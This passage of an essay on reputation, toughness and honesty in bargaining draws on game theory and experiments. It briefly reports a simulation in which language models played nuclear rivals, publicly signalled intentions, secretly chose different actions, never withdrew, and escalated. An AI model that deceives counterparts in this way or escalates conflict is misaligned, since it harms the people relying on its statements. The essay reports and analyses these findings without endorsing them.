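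An ordinary chain earns 34 over the whole series, whereas under Selten's argument it would earn nothing. It fights no price wars in the first 17 towns, and the rivals' belief stays at 10% because none of them opens there. They stay out because they can see that the chain would find a war worthwhile. If a rival did open in town 5, sharing the market with him would cost the chain the 24 it still expects to earn in towns 6 to 17.

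The first 11 towns are still safe if rivals see only one chance in a thousand that the chain likes fighting. The rival's own stake matters more. If *b* is 0.8, a rival loses only 0.2 in a war, and even a 10% chance that the chain likes fighting protects just the first ten towns. With these payoffs, a chain that values the next town's earnings at less than a third of this town's is too impatient to fight, and gives way to the first rival who opens.

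Milgrom and Roberts find the same pattern in a model where rivals have a different doubt. The rivals suspect that the chain may be following a simple rule, such as fighting every entrant whatever the cost. As this doubt shrinks towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the chance that the threat of one keeps a rival out does not necessarily fall.

These results depend on what the rivals suspect. Kreps and Wilson share the worry that a theorist can derive almost any behaviour by giving the rivals the right small doubt, and they concede that game theory doesn't help in choosing it. Evidence from business is suggestive at best. Milgrom and Roberts cite government studies of shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but they say it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter anyone else.

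### Twenty buyers and a low offer

The rule also applies to bargaining, with a low offer in place of a rival's new shop. Suppose the seller with a cost of 60 sells identical items to 20 buyers, one after another, and each buyer values an item at 100. Buyers think there is a 10% chance that she would rather lose a sale than accept an insulting offer of 65, and each can see how she treated earlier buyers. Each buyer makes one offer, either 65 or the price buyers think she might insist on. If she refuses 65, she gives up a gain of 5.

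A buyer who pays 80 gains 20. If he offers 65, he gains 35 when the seller accepts and nothing when she refuses, so he pays 80 only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is at least 15/35, or 43%. This fraction replaces *b* in Kreps and Wilson's rule. The table applies the rule to several prices, again with a prior of 0.10.

| Price she is thought to insist on | Chance of refusal needed to make a buyer pay it | Buyers who pay it | Seller's expected total gain |
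|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 43% | first 18 | 370 |
| 85 | 57% | first 16 | 420 |
| 90 | 71% | first 14 | 450 |
| 95 | 86% | first 6 | 280 |

A seller who accepted 65 from everyone would gain 100 in total, so a seller who retaliates gains more at every price in the table. She gains the most at 90, where she takes three quarters of the surplus. At 95 her threat weakens because a buyer who gives in keeps only 5, so has little to lose by testing her. The arithmetic does not favour an equal split, so a reputation for punishing low offers can help a seller exploit others as well as protect her from exploitation.

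### Known refusals in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to divide a sum, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, which puts the responder in the weaker position. But Fehr and Fischbacher report in *The nature of human altruism* (2003) that responders are very likely to reject offers of less than a quarter of the sum, and usually say they do so because the offers are unfair.

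Fehr and Fischbacher then tested what happens when refusals become known. Their subjects played ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, each with a new partner, and responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. The average minimum rose from about 3 when proposers could not see a responder's history to more than 4 when they could, and proposers had to offer more. Of 94 responders, 82% raised their minimum and the rest left it roughly unchanged. In sessions that ran the conditions in the opposite order, the minimum fell as soon as proposers could no longer see the histories.

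Responders held out for about 3 even when no later proposer could know of it, so most of the minimum reflects retaliation for its own sake. The extra unit they held out for when their record was public looks like an investment in reputation. Even then, they asked for less than half on average.

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, asked whether such behaviour could arise without anyone reasoning about it. They simulated 100 players, each with a fixed offer and a fixed minimum they would accept. Players who earned more left more copies of themselves, with small random changes. Offers and minimums both fell close to zero when players knew nothing about past games, but rose to nearly half of the sum when enough players learned which offers a responder had accepted.

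A simpler version of the game, with only a high and a low offer, shows why. Some players make high offers but would accept low ones. When proposers have no information about what responders accept, these players do as well as those who insist on high offers, so their numbers can drift upwards until making low offers becomes profitable. If proposers learn even occasionally that a responder accepts low offers, some offer her a little less. Insisting on a high offer then earns more than accepting a low one, and the drift stops. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and punishment*, likewise conclude that the possibility of punishing or rewarding others does not by itself produce fair behaviour, but that reputation can.

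Players in the simulation are equally likely to be proposers and responders, and the near-equal split depends on the restriction that none may demand more as a responder than it keeps as a proposer. Nowak and colleagues note that if they drop this restriction and proposers know every responder's minimum exactly, responders end up with almost the whole sum. The restriction makes some sense for people who swap roles, but an AI agent that only ever sells has no such reason to moderate its demands.

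### A threat needs a promise

In the chain-store game, the rules guarantee that a rival who stays out never faces a price war. Outside a model, someone who makes a threat has to convince the other side that giving in will prevent the threatened harm. A ransomware gang, for example, encrypts a company's files and sells it the key. Suppose the files are worth 100 to the company. Let *r* be the chance that it loses them if it refuses to pay, and *s* the chance that it loses them even if it pays. Paying reduces its expected loss by 100 × (*r* − *s*), so this is the most it should pay.

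If the gang always destroys the files of companies that refuse and always delivers a working key to those that pay, it can ask for nearly 100. If the key works only half the time, it can't get more than 50. If the gang never delivers a working key, it can get nothing, however reliably it punishes refusal. Once *r* has reached 100%, the gang can raise its price only by delivering working keys more reliably. An extortionist therefore gains from being known to keep its promises to those who pay, even if it lies about everything else.

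The company also has to believe that the gang won't come back. If every payment brings another demand for the same amount with probability one half, a ransom of 40 will cost 80 on average. A promise not to publish stolen documents is even less credible, because the gang can keep a copy and make the same threat again.

The seller has a milder form of the same problem. If she has refused offers of 90 as well as 65, buyers learn that she is difficult, but not that raising an offer helps. A record of retaliation deters best when others can see which acts provoked the retaliation and that better behaviour ended it.

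### Misread acts, feuds and counterparts that ignore threats

An agent that misreads what others do weakens its threat, because it punishes some who gave in and spares some who didn't. Suppose the seller means to refuse every low offer and accept every adequate one, but does the opposite in a fraction *e* of cases. At a price of 80, a buyer who pays gains 20(1 − *e*) on average and one who offers 65 gains 35*e*, so paying is better until the error rate reaches about 36%. At a price of 95, offering 65 becomes better once the error rate passes 12.5%, so a more extreme demand leaves much less room for mistakes.

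Mistakes do more damage when both sides retaliate. Tit for Tat is a rule for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. If two players use it and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until the game ends or another accident breaks the cycle. A more generous version forgives one defection in ten, which ends the cycle after about ten retaliations on average.

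Feuds can also start without any mistake. Kreps and Wilson consider a single rival who can open repeatedly and who, the chain suspects, might open even if a price war were certain. Now both have a reputation to protect, and the result resembles the war of attrition between two stubborn bargainers. With the earlier payoffs, continuous play and a suspicion of 10% on each side, the rival backs down at once with a probability of 68%. Otherwise a price war begins, which hurts both sides and can last for up to nine tenths of the available time. If the chain's suspicion of the rival were 32% instead, an ordinary player on either side would expect to gain nothing, because the expected losses from fighting would cancel the expected gains from winning.

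Buyers who come once have little reason to fight back this hard, but two firms whose agents renegotiate every month do.

Some counterparts don't respond to threats. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a few rivals find a market so attractive that they open even when a price war is certain. If a fraction *g* of the buyers are programs that always offer 65, the seller has to refuse them all to keep her record clean, giving up 5 each time, while she collects 20 from each of the remaining buyers. Over a long series this is worth doing as long as 20(1 − *g*) is more than 5, which means that fewer than three quarters of the buyers are such programs. But she now has to carry out her threat, and each refusal wastes a surplus of 40. If nobody else were watching, she would do better to take the 65, so a program known to ignore threats will receive few of them in private.

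### What language models did with retaliation and threats

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had small commercial models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other and against fixed rules such as Tit for Tat. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, depending on the tournament. As in Metopia, the fear of lasting retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round, which was true in the first two settings but not the third.

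Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly this way, cooperating in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves across the three tournaments. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96%, so its cooperation was highest in the tournament where it made least sense. In that last tournament, high scorers multiplied between phases. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated.

Gemini was also less forgiving than GPT-4o mini. When matches ended with a probability of 10%, Gemini returned to cooperating only 3% of the time after an opponent had cheated it, compared with 16% for GPT-4o mini. Both forgave more often, at 11% and 23%, in a tournament where the experimenters kept adding a player that moved at random. Neither could win back Grim Trigger, a rule that never forgives. Over 20 matches, Gemini averaged 22 points against it, compared with 38 against a rule that can return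 to cooperation. Matches varied in length, so the gap is only a rough measure, but it fits the argument that permanent punishment gives the other side no reason to cooperate again.

Models that punished more severely did not consistently do better. In one tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63% of the time and grew from 4 players to 5. Gemini forgave 9% of the time and reached 6, while GPT-4o mini forgave 47% of the time and fell to 3. The experimenters ran each tournament only once, so differences of one or two players may be due to chance.

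This evidence is about retaliation within a pair. The models exchanged no messages, and every match began with an empty record, so a model could not earn a reputation that its next opponent would know about.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models publicly signalled an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the signal. They could remember how far a rival's past actions had departed from its signals. Such a record matters when rivals draw conclusions from it, as one model did when it wrote that a rival's mismatches suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control".

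Payne reports that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. No model ever accommodated its rival or withdrew, although their options included surrender. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. This looks like the feud between two retaliators, where each side's credibility gives the other a reason to stand firm.

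The simulation is weaker evidence about bargaining over a price. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a model had little to gain by giving in, whereas a buyer who gives in to a demand for 90 still gains 10. The simulation also occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one without telling the rival that it was an accident, and some of the counter-escalation may have been a response to these accidents.

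Deadlines strongly affected the results. GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games with a time limit and none without one, while Claude won only 33% with a time limit and all of its games without one. A counterpart that judged either model by its play in one setting would have been badly prepared for the other.

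## How a reputation for honesty creates and protects value

A reputation for stubbornness or retaliation mostly moves surplus from one side to the other, and the parties lose some of it in the process. A reputation for honesty can also add to the surplus, because many worthwhile deals fail when neither side knows what the other would accept.

### Deals that fail because both sides hide their limits

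In the sale with a surplus of 40, both parties could tell that a deal was possible. Suppose instead that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and that each party knows only its own figure. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this case in 1983 using a procedure in which each side writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade.

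A seller whose cost is 60 can do better than asking for 60. If she asks for 61, she gets half a unit more in every deal that still goes through, and she loses only the deals in which the buyer offered between 60 and 61, which would have earned her almost nothing. The more she asks for, the more the lost deals would have been worth to her, and at some price the gain and the loss balance. The buyer reasons the same way in the other direction. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 25, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 8⅓.

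Our seller therefore asks for 65. A buyer with a value of 100 offers 75, and they trade at 70. A buyer with a value of 80 offers about 61.7, so there is no sale, although one would have created a surplus of 20. Under the two formulas, the buyer's price reaches the seller's only if *v* − *c* is at least 25, a quarter of the range.

Theorists usually set the range at 0 to 1, which makes the threshold 1/4. The frequency of a possible gain of size *x* is proportional to 1 − *x*, so small gains are more common than large ones. If all worthwhile trades took place, the expected surplus would be the integral of *x*(1 − *x*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Because the parties trade only when the gain is at least 1/4, the integral starts there and the surplus is 9/64, a loss of about 16%. A worthwhile trade exists half the time, but the parties trade only 28% of the time.

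Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can beat 9/64 in this case if either side may walk away, no outsider subsidises the deal, and each party misreports its figure whenever doing so benefits it. Adding a second round of offers, for example, would lead both parties to ask for more in the first. Cramton and Dees's version of the general result is roughly that some waste is unavoidable when self-interested parties are unsure whether a worthwhile deal exists and can show strength only by costly means such as delay.

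A party whose statements others believe has an easier way to avoid losing worthwhile trades. If both sides could state their figures credibly, they would make every such trade and recover the missing 16% of the gains. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* applies this argument to machine learning and cites an experiment by Lewis and others. Their negotiating agent, after training by trial and error, failed to reach agreement with people more often than a model that imitated people did.

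### Who keeps the recovered surplus

Suppose the seller's reputation for honesty is so good that the buyer believes whatever she tells him about her cost. She says it is 60. He doesn't reveal that he values the item at 100, and he offers 61, which he says is final. If she believes him, she accepts and gets 1 of the 40 in surplus.

The table works out the averages when cost and value can again be anywhere between 0 and 100.

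| What the parties do | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hide their figures and write down prices | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Seller reveals her cost, buyer names a final price | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Both reveal, then split the gain equally | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Both hide, seller names a final price | 8.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 |

If the seller reveals her cost, the total surplus rises by nearly a fifth, but she gets none of it. She does better if the buyer is equally open, but then she depends on his honesty. If he falsely says that his value is 70 and she believes him, they trade at 65, and he gains 35 instead of 20. If she instead revealed nothing and could make a final offer that the buyer believed, she would earn as much on average as when both are open. The buyer would get half as much as when both are open, and a quarter of the possible surplus would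 be lost.

Toughness can protect a seller who reveals her cost, because she can still hold out for more than the lowest price she would accept, whereas a seller who yields easily would lose by revealing it. In Abreu and Gul's model, the buyer already knows the seller's cost, and a seller with the stronger reputation for stubbornness still sells at 84 nine times in ten.

Another protection is for each side to reveal its limit only if the other does the same. Two people would find this hard to arrange, since each would have to trust the other's figure. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better than people at showing each other their internal workings and at making complicated conditional commitments. Two agents might then disclose their limits only if each could check that the other's figure was the one its principal had set.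 This check would prove only that the agent was honest, since the principal could still have given it a false figure.

### Saying nothing false while keeping the limit private

A safer policy is to make no false statements but keep the reservation price secret, which honesty as defined earlier permits. The seller whose cost is 60 can still ask for 65, so this policy does not by itself recover the 16%, and an agent that follows it will still miss many of the smaller trades when price is the only issue. The agent gains from being believed about other things, such as the quality of what it sells, the existence of a rival bid, or what it will do next month.

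Quality can matter more than the missed trades. Suppose the seller can supply a sound item, which costs her 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, or a poor one, which costs her 30 and is worth 45. The buyer can't tell which he has until he uses it. Every seller has a reason to call her item sound, so he ignores the claim and pays no more than 45. No seller will then supply a sound item, and the surplus is 15 instead of 40. Cramton and Dees call this an example of George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers trust a seller's claims about quality, she can supply the sound item and create the other 25 without revealing her costs.

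How much a speaker without a reputation can convey depends on how far his interests differ from the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker with private information will, in equilibrium, reveal only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a client knows that a repair needs somewhere between 0 and 100 hours of work, with every figure equally likely, and always wants 10 hours more than the firm would supply if it knew the truth. The most he can credibly convey is whether the job needs more or less than 30 hours. If he wanted only 1 hour more, he could credibly name one of seven ranges. If he wanted 25 hours more, nothing he said would tell the firm anything. In the 10-hour case, the firm would believe "about 40 hours" only from a client with a reputation for honesty.

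### Trades across several issues

Parties who negotiate several issues at once often have interests that partly agree, and being honest about those shared interests gives away little bargaining advantage. Suppose the seller can add either fast delivery, which raises the surplus from 40 to 50 as before, or installation, which costs her 5 and is worth only 3 to the buyer. If she asks which he would rather have and he answers truthfully, she avoids adding installation, which would reduce the surplus to 38. She learns from his answer which option he prefers, but not that he would pay 100 for the item itself.

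The buyer may still be tempted to lie. Cramton and Dees cite a 1990 study by Thompson, who found that successful, experienced bargainers disguised interests they shared with the other side so that they could present what they already wanted as a concession. Suppose March delivery is worth 6 more than June delivery to the buyer and 4 more to the seller. The buyer says he prefers June, then agrees to March in return for a price cut of 3. He gains 9 and she gains 1. But she may believe him and offer June, and then both lose the gains from March. Compared with agreeing to March honestly, he gains 3 if the lie works and loses 6 if it fails, so lying is worthwhile only if it works more than two-thirds of the time.

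An honest buyer gets his 6 every time. With ten such issues, a deceptive buyer would have to remember ten false preferences and hope the seller accepted none of them. The burden of remembering probably matters less to a program than to a person, but a program's counterpart still can't know which of its stated preferences to accept.

### Credibility earned on small deals and spent on a large one

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies how a listener should decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener acts on each report and then learns whether it was true. Only a record of accurate reports can make the adviser credible, so an enemy also has a reason to build one. Cramton and Dees give the example of a double agent who supplies accurate information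 until a lie would do the most damage, then betrays her superior and moves on.

A seller may be tempted to cheat a buyer even when she bears him no ill will. Suppose she supplies him every month, and after each order there is a 90% chance of another. He pays 80 for a sound item that costs her 60, so she gains 20. She could gain 50 by sending a poor item that costs her 30, but he would find out and never come back. Her expected gain from later orders is 20 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 180, so she sends the sound item rather than lose that for an extra 30.

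Then an order arrives for ten times the usual quantity. Cheating on it would earn her an extra 300, which is more than the 180 she would lose. With these numbers she is honest about any order up to six times the usual size and cheats on anything larger.

The buyer's experience with small orders gives him little evidence of how the seller will handle a large one. A seller who never cheats and one who cheats only on large orders behave identically on small ones, so a hundred sound items would not change his belief about which kind she is. The size of the deals in a record matters more than their number. He can protect himself by splitting an order for twelve times the usual quantity into four deliveries and paying for each after inspecting it. She would gain 90 by cheating on any one delivery but lose at least 180.

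Sobel's theory justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because the value of future dealings takes the place of a contract as long as no single deal is too big. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the literature that followed typically describes an early period of building trust, then exploitation, which destroys trust from then on.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested whether people fall for this. Each subject in the role of receiver faced the same sender for twenty rounds. Some senders always told the truth, and the others had interests opposed to the receiver's. In each round, the sender made a factual claim, and the receiver stated a belief about it and then learned whether the sender had lied. The fifth round counted for more than the rest.

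About a quarter of the time, hostile senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, and this tactic earned them more than any other observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no caution in the fifth round. If one sender in five is truthful, a quarter of the hostile senders wait until the fifth round to lie, and the rest lie earlier, then four true reports should raise a receiver's belief that the sender is truthful from 20% to only 50%. A receiver who assumes that hostile senders lie at random half the time would reach 80%. Ettinger and Jehiel explain their results similarly, by supposing that three quarters of the subjects reasoned coarsely about how the other side behaves.

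Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, models a sender who communicates with a succession of receivers, none of whom know how much the sender dislikes lying. The possibility that the sender would never lie, whatever the gain, lowers the payoff of every type of sender who could be tempted to lie.

### Promises that can change with circumstances

A negotiator with a reputation for keeping its word can change its terms when its costs change, as long as it announces them, whereas a stubborn negotiator has to make the same demand whatever its costs. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, work out what this flexibility is worth to a firm that serves one customer after another. The firm gains 1 by supplying high quality to a trusting customer when its cost is low, and loses 1 by doing so when its cost is high. Customers never learn the cost.

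If the cost of supplying high quality is low 60% of the time, a firm that has to supply it every time to keep its customers' trust earns 0.2 on average. If customers believe what a firm tells them, it can promise high quality when the cost is low and admit to low quality otherwise. Customers then don't buy when the cost is high, and the firm earns 0.6 on average.

But an honest firm can get stuck without its customers' trust. If customers suspect that only a cheat would promise high quality, an honest firm loses credibility by promising it. It therefore announces low quality every time, earns nothing, and never gets to prove the customers wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the firm avoids this problem if it sometimes has no choice about quality and customers know this, for instance because an inspection occasionally forces it to supply high quality. Honest firms must then promise high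 quality on some days, so the promise can't be strong evidence of cheating, and each promise kept to a doubtful customer wins back some trust. If the firm has a 1% chance of being able to supply only high quality and a 1% chance of being able to supply only low quality, a sufficiently patient firm earns an average payoff of at least about 0.57 in every equilibrium.

### How people treat negotiators they think are honest

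A reputation for honesty may also change what the other side says. In *When negotiators with honest reputations are less (and more) likely to be deceived* (2020), SimanTov-Nachlieli, Har-Vardi and Moran report four main experiments and three preliminary ones. Participants negotiated with strangers who had a reputation for being proficient, friendly or honest, and the researchers measured how much the participants deceived them. In two of the main experiments, the researchers had measured each participant's general tendency to lie in an earlier session. In the last main experiment, the parties negotiated by live text chat.

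Participants deceived counterparts with a reputation for honesty less than they deceived those with a reputation for friendliness or proficiency. They trusted the honest counterparts' integrity more, expected to feel more guilt and less pride if they lied to them, and expected them to be truthful in return if they told the truth. Friendly negotiators also seem cooperative, but a reputation for friendliness did not give the same protection. A record of honesty therefore protects a principal's agent from deception better than a pleasant manner does.

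The advantage disappeared when the counterpart was deceptive despite this reputation. In some cases it reversed, and participants deceived the supposedly honest negotiator more than they deceived the others. This happened especially among people who do not usually lie in negotiations, perhaps because they feel more strongly than habitual liars that a hypocrite no longer deserves the truth. If so, a negotiator caught being deceptive loses the honesty of the people most likely to offer it.

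These experiments cover a single encounter with a stranger, and hearing fewer lies does not guarantee a better price. Still, a seller who hears a buyer's true value of 100 instead of a false 70 is in a much better position to ask for 80.

In three experiments reported in *Honesty biases trustworthiness impressions*, Bellucci and Park found that participants preferred to trust others who shared truthful information, especially those who did so consistently, and reciprocated with more trust in a later interaction. Participants' trust did not depend on whether the honesty had benefited them at the time, and signs of dishonesty reduced it.

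A record of past behavior seems to encourage cooperation more than a promise does. In a trust game, an investor decides whether to hand money to an allocator, who can keep all the returns or share them. Nick Feltovich let some investors see the allocator's previous decision and others receive a message from the allocator. Seeing the decision raised cooperation and total earnings substantially, but the messages had little effect. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, defenders did deter opponents with costless threats, so messages without a record behind them may work better as threats than as promises, though the two games differ in many other ways.

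Negotiators seem to know that honesty matters to their reputation. SimanTov-Nachlieli, Moran and Har-Vardi, in *The Advantage of Having an Honest Reputation*, found that negotiators most wanted to seem honest, then skilled, then friendly. *Your Good Name* (2012) reports an online experiment in which 343 respondents found questionable tactics less acceptable the more the tactics seemed to endanger a negotiator's reputation. Both findings concern what people say they want or approve of, and people who want to seem honest can still lie when they expect nobody to find out.

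### Building trust with someone who may cheat

Cramton and Dees wrote their advice for negotiators who would like to be honest but fear that the other side won't be. In their view, people often deceive defensively, because they expect to be deceived and don't want to expose a weakness. Such people tend to notice when they have trusted too much, because they remember being cheated, but they rarely notice the good deals they missed by trusting too little.

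Their remedy is to take small risks early. A negotiator who wants the other side's trust should show some first, where the possible damage is limited and the result will be visible before the final contract. A buyer might pay for a sample order in advance, or a seller might let the buyer see one set of accounts. If the other side abuses the trust, the negotiator should object, because tolerating abuse invites more of it. Negotiators should also keep even minor promises and be candid about anything the other side already knows or could check, since a lie about such things would undo the trust built so far.

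Small steps reveal a careless cheat but not a clever opportunist who, like Sobel's enemy, cooperates until the stakes are high. Cramton and Dees acknowledge that the opportunist is the more serious risk, so they recommend combining trust with protection: checking facts, getting important claims in writing, and asking for collateral or a warranty.

A buyer can deter cheating without checking every claim. If a seller would lose ten times what she gains by cheating, checking one claim in ten at random is enough. The monthly seller gains 30 by cheating on an ordinary order and loses 180 if the buyer finds out, so the buyer could inspect one order in six. For orders three times the usual size, he would need to inspect one in two.

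Some warranties make claims about price credible. Cramton and Dees give the example of a shop that promises to pay a customer double the difference if it sells the same item for less within six months. Suppose our seller has sold one item at 80 with this promise, and another buyer offers her 75. She would gain 15 from him but owe the earlier customer 10. With three earlier customers she would owe 30, so the next buyer can work out that she means it when she says she won't sell at 75. The warranty makes her both honest and tough, though Cramton and Dees note that such guarantees can reduce price competition.

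Checking a counterpart's reputation can be unreliable. Cramton and Dees report that one of them asked a group of mid-level executives whether they would give an honest reference for a former employee whom their firm had dismissed for unethical conduct. The vast majority said they would not mention the conduct unless the person asking was a friend or a manager in their own company. Cramton and Dees therefore suggest asking for specific references, such as a landlord's last three tenants, instead of letting the other side choose them.

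They do not rule out deception in self-defence. A negotiator who is open to exploitation and has good reason to distrust the other side may be prudent to send misleading signals that hide the weakness. They consider this risky, because a lie that comes to light can provoke more lies, and people who later hear about the first lie may never learn what provoked it.

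## Whether being known as tough has paid human negotiators

In Abreu and Gul's model, a seller who might be obstinate often sells at 84 instead of about 80, because an ordinary buyer can only wait or give in. Real counterparts who hear that a negotiator is tough can also hide what they want, bargain harder themselves, or stop looking for terms that suit both sides. Researchers have found that toughness helps negotiators in some settings and hurts them in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how many issues the parties had to settle and what the counterpart had heard beforehand.

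### A made-up reputation for claiming value

Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, paired relative novices at random with more experienced negotiators and had them bargain by email. They told half the novices that their counterpart was an expert in distributive negotiation, or claiming value. They did not tell the other half, the control group, this. The researchers had invented the reputation, so it gave the novices no real information about the person they faced.

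Novices who were warned that their counterparts were tough thought worse of those counterparts' intentions. They used more tactics for claiming value and fewer for creating it, and their deals produced a smaller surplus. Experienced negotiators without a reputation for toughness used their experience to get more for themselves, but those with one lost this advantage.

This can happen in the sale where fast delivery raises the surplus from 40 to 50. A buyer who has heard that the seller is expert at taking the larger share has good reason not to mention that he is in a hurry. If he keeps quiet, they agree on slow delivery and the surplus stays at 40. If he also bargains harder over the price, the seller gets a smaller share of it.

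This doesn't contradict the theory of stubborn bargainers, because the novices had heard that their counterparts were skilled at claiming value, not that they were obstinate. Such a warning doesn't suggest that the counterpart will walk away, so it gives a novice more reason to guard his information than to concede. The label described toughness in a loose sense and did not mention lying, though novices who already thought badly of their counterparts may have suspected that too.

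A reputation for toughness can also change how a negotiator behaves. *Why First Impressions Matter in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes research in which some negotiators were randomly given a competitive reputation. Their counterparts treated them with suspicion, and they responded by acting tough. They shared little information and failed to win concessions, and both sides ended up with poor deals. An AI agent that bargained the same way however it was treated would avoid this reaction, but its counterpart would still withhold information.

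### A reputation for cooperation

*Reputation in Negotiation* (Schneider, Tinsley and Cambria, 2018) examines both competitive and cooperative reputations. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, buyers and sellers in the laboratory part negotiated several issues at once. Negotiators who believed their counterpart was competitive withheld more about their interests, needs and priorities, and reached worse deals than pairs who had heard nothing about each other. Those who believed their counterpart was cooperative shared sensitive information and reached better deals than the uninformed pairs.

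Both sides did better even when only one party had the cooperative reputation. The researchers had expected some negotiators to exploit a cooperative counterpart, but the negotiators did not. This is encouraging given the case of the seller who revealed her cost and kept none of the surplus, though revealing one's priorities is safer than revealing one's reservation price.

The two labels differ in more than toughness. Schneider and colleagues describe the cooperative negotiator as a trustworthy problem solver who wants value for everyone, and the competitive negotiator as someone who uses power to get a better deal for herself. The cooperative label combines honesty with concern for the other side, so a truthful negotiator who never gives ground on price fits neither description. In the experiments on honest reputations, people lied less to counterparts known for honesty than to those known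 for friendliness, which suggests that trustworthiness may account for much of the cooperative label's benefit.

Schneider and colleagues also examined hostage negotiations, where they expected force to be more useful. Force, or the threat of it, helped only to get people talking, and after that a cooperative approach worked better. In one case an armed man refused to speak again to a negotiator who had pressed him to surrender, and many hours later gave himself up to another negotiator who had shown concern for him. He was reacting to how the two negotiators treated him, so the case is little evidence of how a negotiator's existing reputation affects the outcome.

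### How lawyers rate one another

Lawyers' opinions of each other come from experience, unlike the labels that experimenters make up in the laboratory. *Shattering Negotiation Myths* (Schneider, 2002) reports a study in which more than 700 lawyers in Chicago and Milwaukee evaluated other lawyers' negotiating styles and effectiveness, rating them on lists of adjectives, techniques and goals. The rated lawyers fell into four groups: true problem-solving, cautious problem-solving, ethical adversarial and unethical adversarial.

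Schneider found that lawyers saw adversarial negotiators as less effective, and unethical adversarial ones as even less so. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the respondents considered 72% of the true problem solvers effective and 75% of the unethical adversarial lawyers ineffective. They also rated assertive and empathetic negotiators as more effective, and tended to describe ineffective ones as stubborn, arrogant and egotistical. So lawyers did not rate colleagues as less effective just for being firm.

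The survey separates ethical from unethical adversaries, so it comes closer than most of this research to distinguishing toughness from dishonesty. But it measures opinions, not money won for clients. A lawyer who pays 90 for something she could have had for 75 never learns this, and may remember the person who charged her as reasonable and competent. She may also call someone ineffective because he was rude or lied to her.

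Another problem is that the unethical group can contain only lawyers whose conduct looked unethical to the other side. A lawyer who deceives without detection may well end up among the problem solvers. The Resolution Systems Institute's *It's Effective and Somewhat Deceptive* summarises research suggesting that many negotiators who call themselves cooperative in fact use a hybrid style, respectful and attentive to the other side's needs but also manipulative. The survey is therefore good evidence that a reputation for dishonesty goes with a reputation for being bad at the job, but much weaker evidence about how much lawyers gain from undetected lies.

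Respondents were more likely to rate cooperative lawyers as effective in Milwaukee, the smaller city. The researchers had expected this, because reputations form more easily in smaller groups.

Schneider later lost faith in such categories. Her 2012 essay *Teaching a New Negotiation Skills Paradigm* describes a negotiator who chats warmly, asks about the other side's interests and finds trades that help both, but refuses to move on the delivery date and takes more than half of the value she helped create. None of the usual style names fits this negotiator. Schneider complains that many people assume an adversarial negotiator must also be unpleasant and unethical, and suggests that the most effective negotiators may be friendly, ethical and very firm.

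### Firm messages about a price

Toughness has worked better when the parties only divide a fixed surplus. Joachim Hüffmeier and colleagues pooled 135 measured effects on economic outcomes from 34 studies of such negotiations and found that hardline strategies brought better results (abstract reprinted in Social Science Space's *Being Tough or Being Nice?*, 2012). These results concern how people bargained, which may not match their reputations.

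Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, isolated the effect of tone by having every buyer open with the same offer. They first asked people to write to the seller of a used phone listed at $155 and offer $115, in either a warm and friendly or a tough and firm style. Among the 355 people who followed the instructions, warm messages averaged 53 words and tough ones 38. Warm writers greeted and thanked the seller and hedged their requests, while tough writers contradicted the seller more and gave more direct orders.

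The researchers then turned these features into messages and sent them to 775 people selling phones on Craigslist, a classified-ads website, asking each for about 20% off. Tough and warm messages were about equally likely to get some discount, at 30.5% and 31.5%. Sellers who offered a discount gave 75% of the amount requested after a tough message and 66% after a warm one. Sellers explicitly refused 24% of the tough messages and 14% of the warm ones, but they ignored warm messages more often.

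The extra saving in the field result is smaller than Jeong and colleagues report. The average phone was priced at $435, so a 20% discount is $87, and nine percentage points of that is about $8. They put the extra saving at $35, which doesn't seem to follow from their own definition of the measure.

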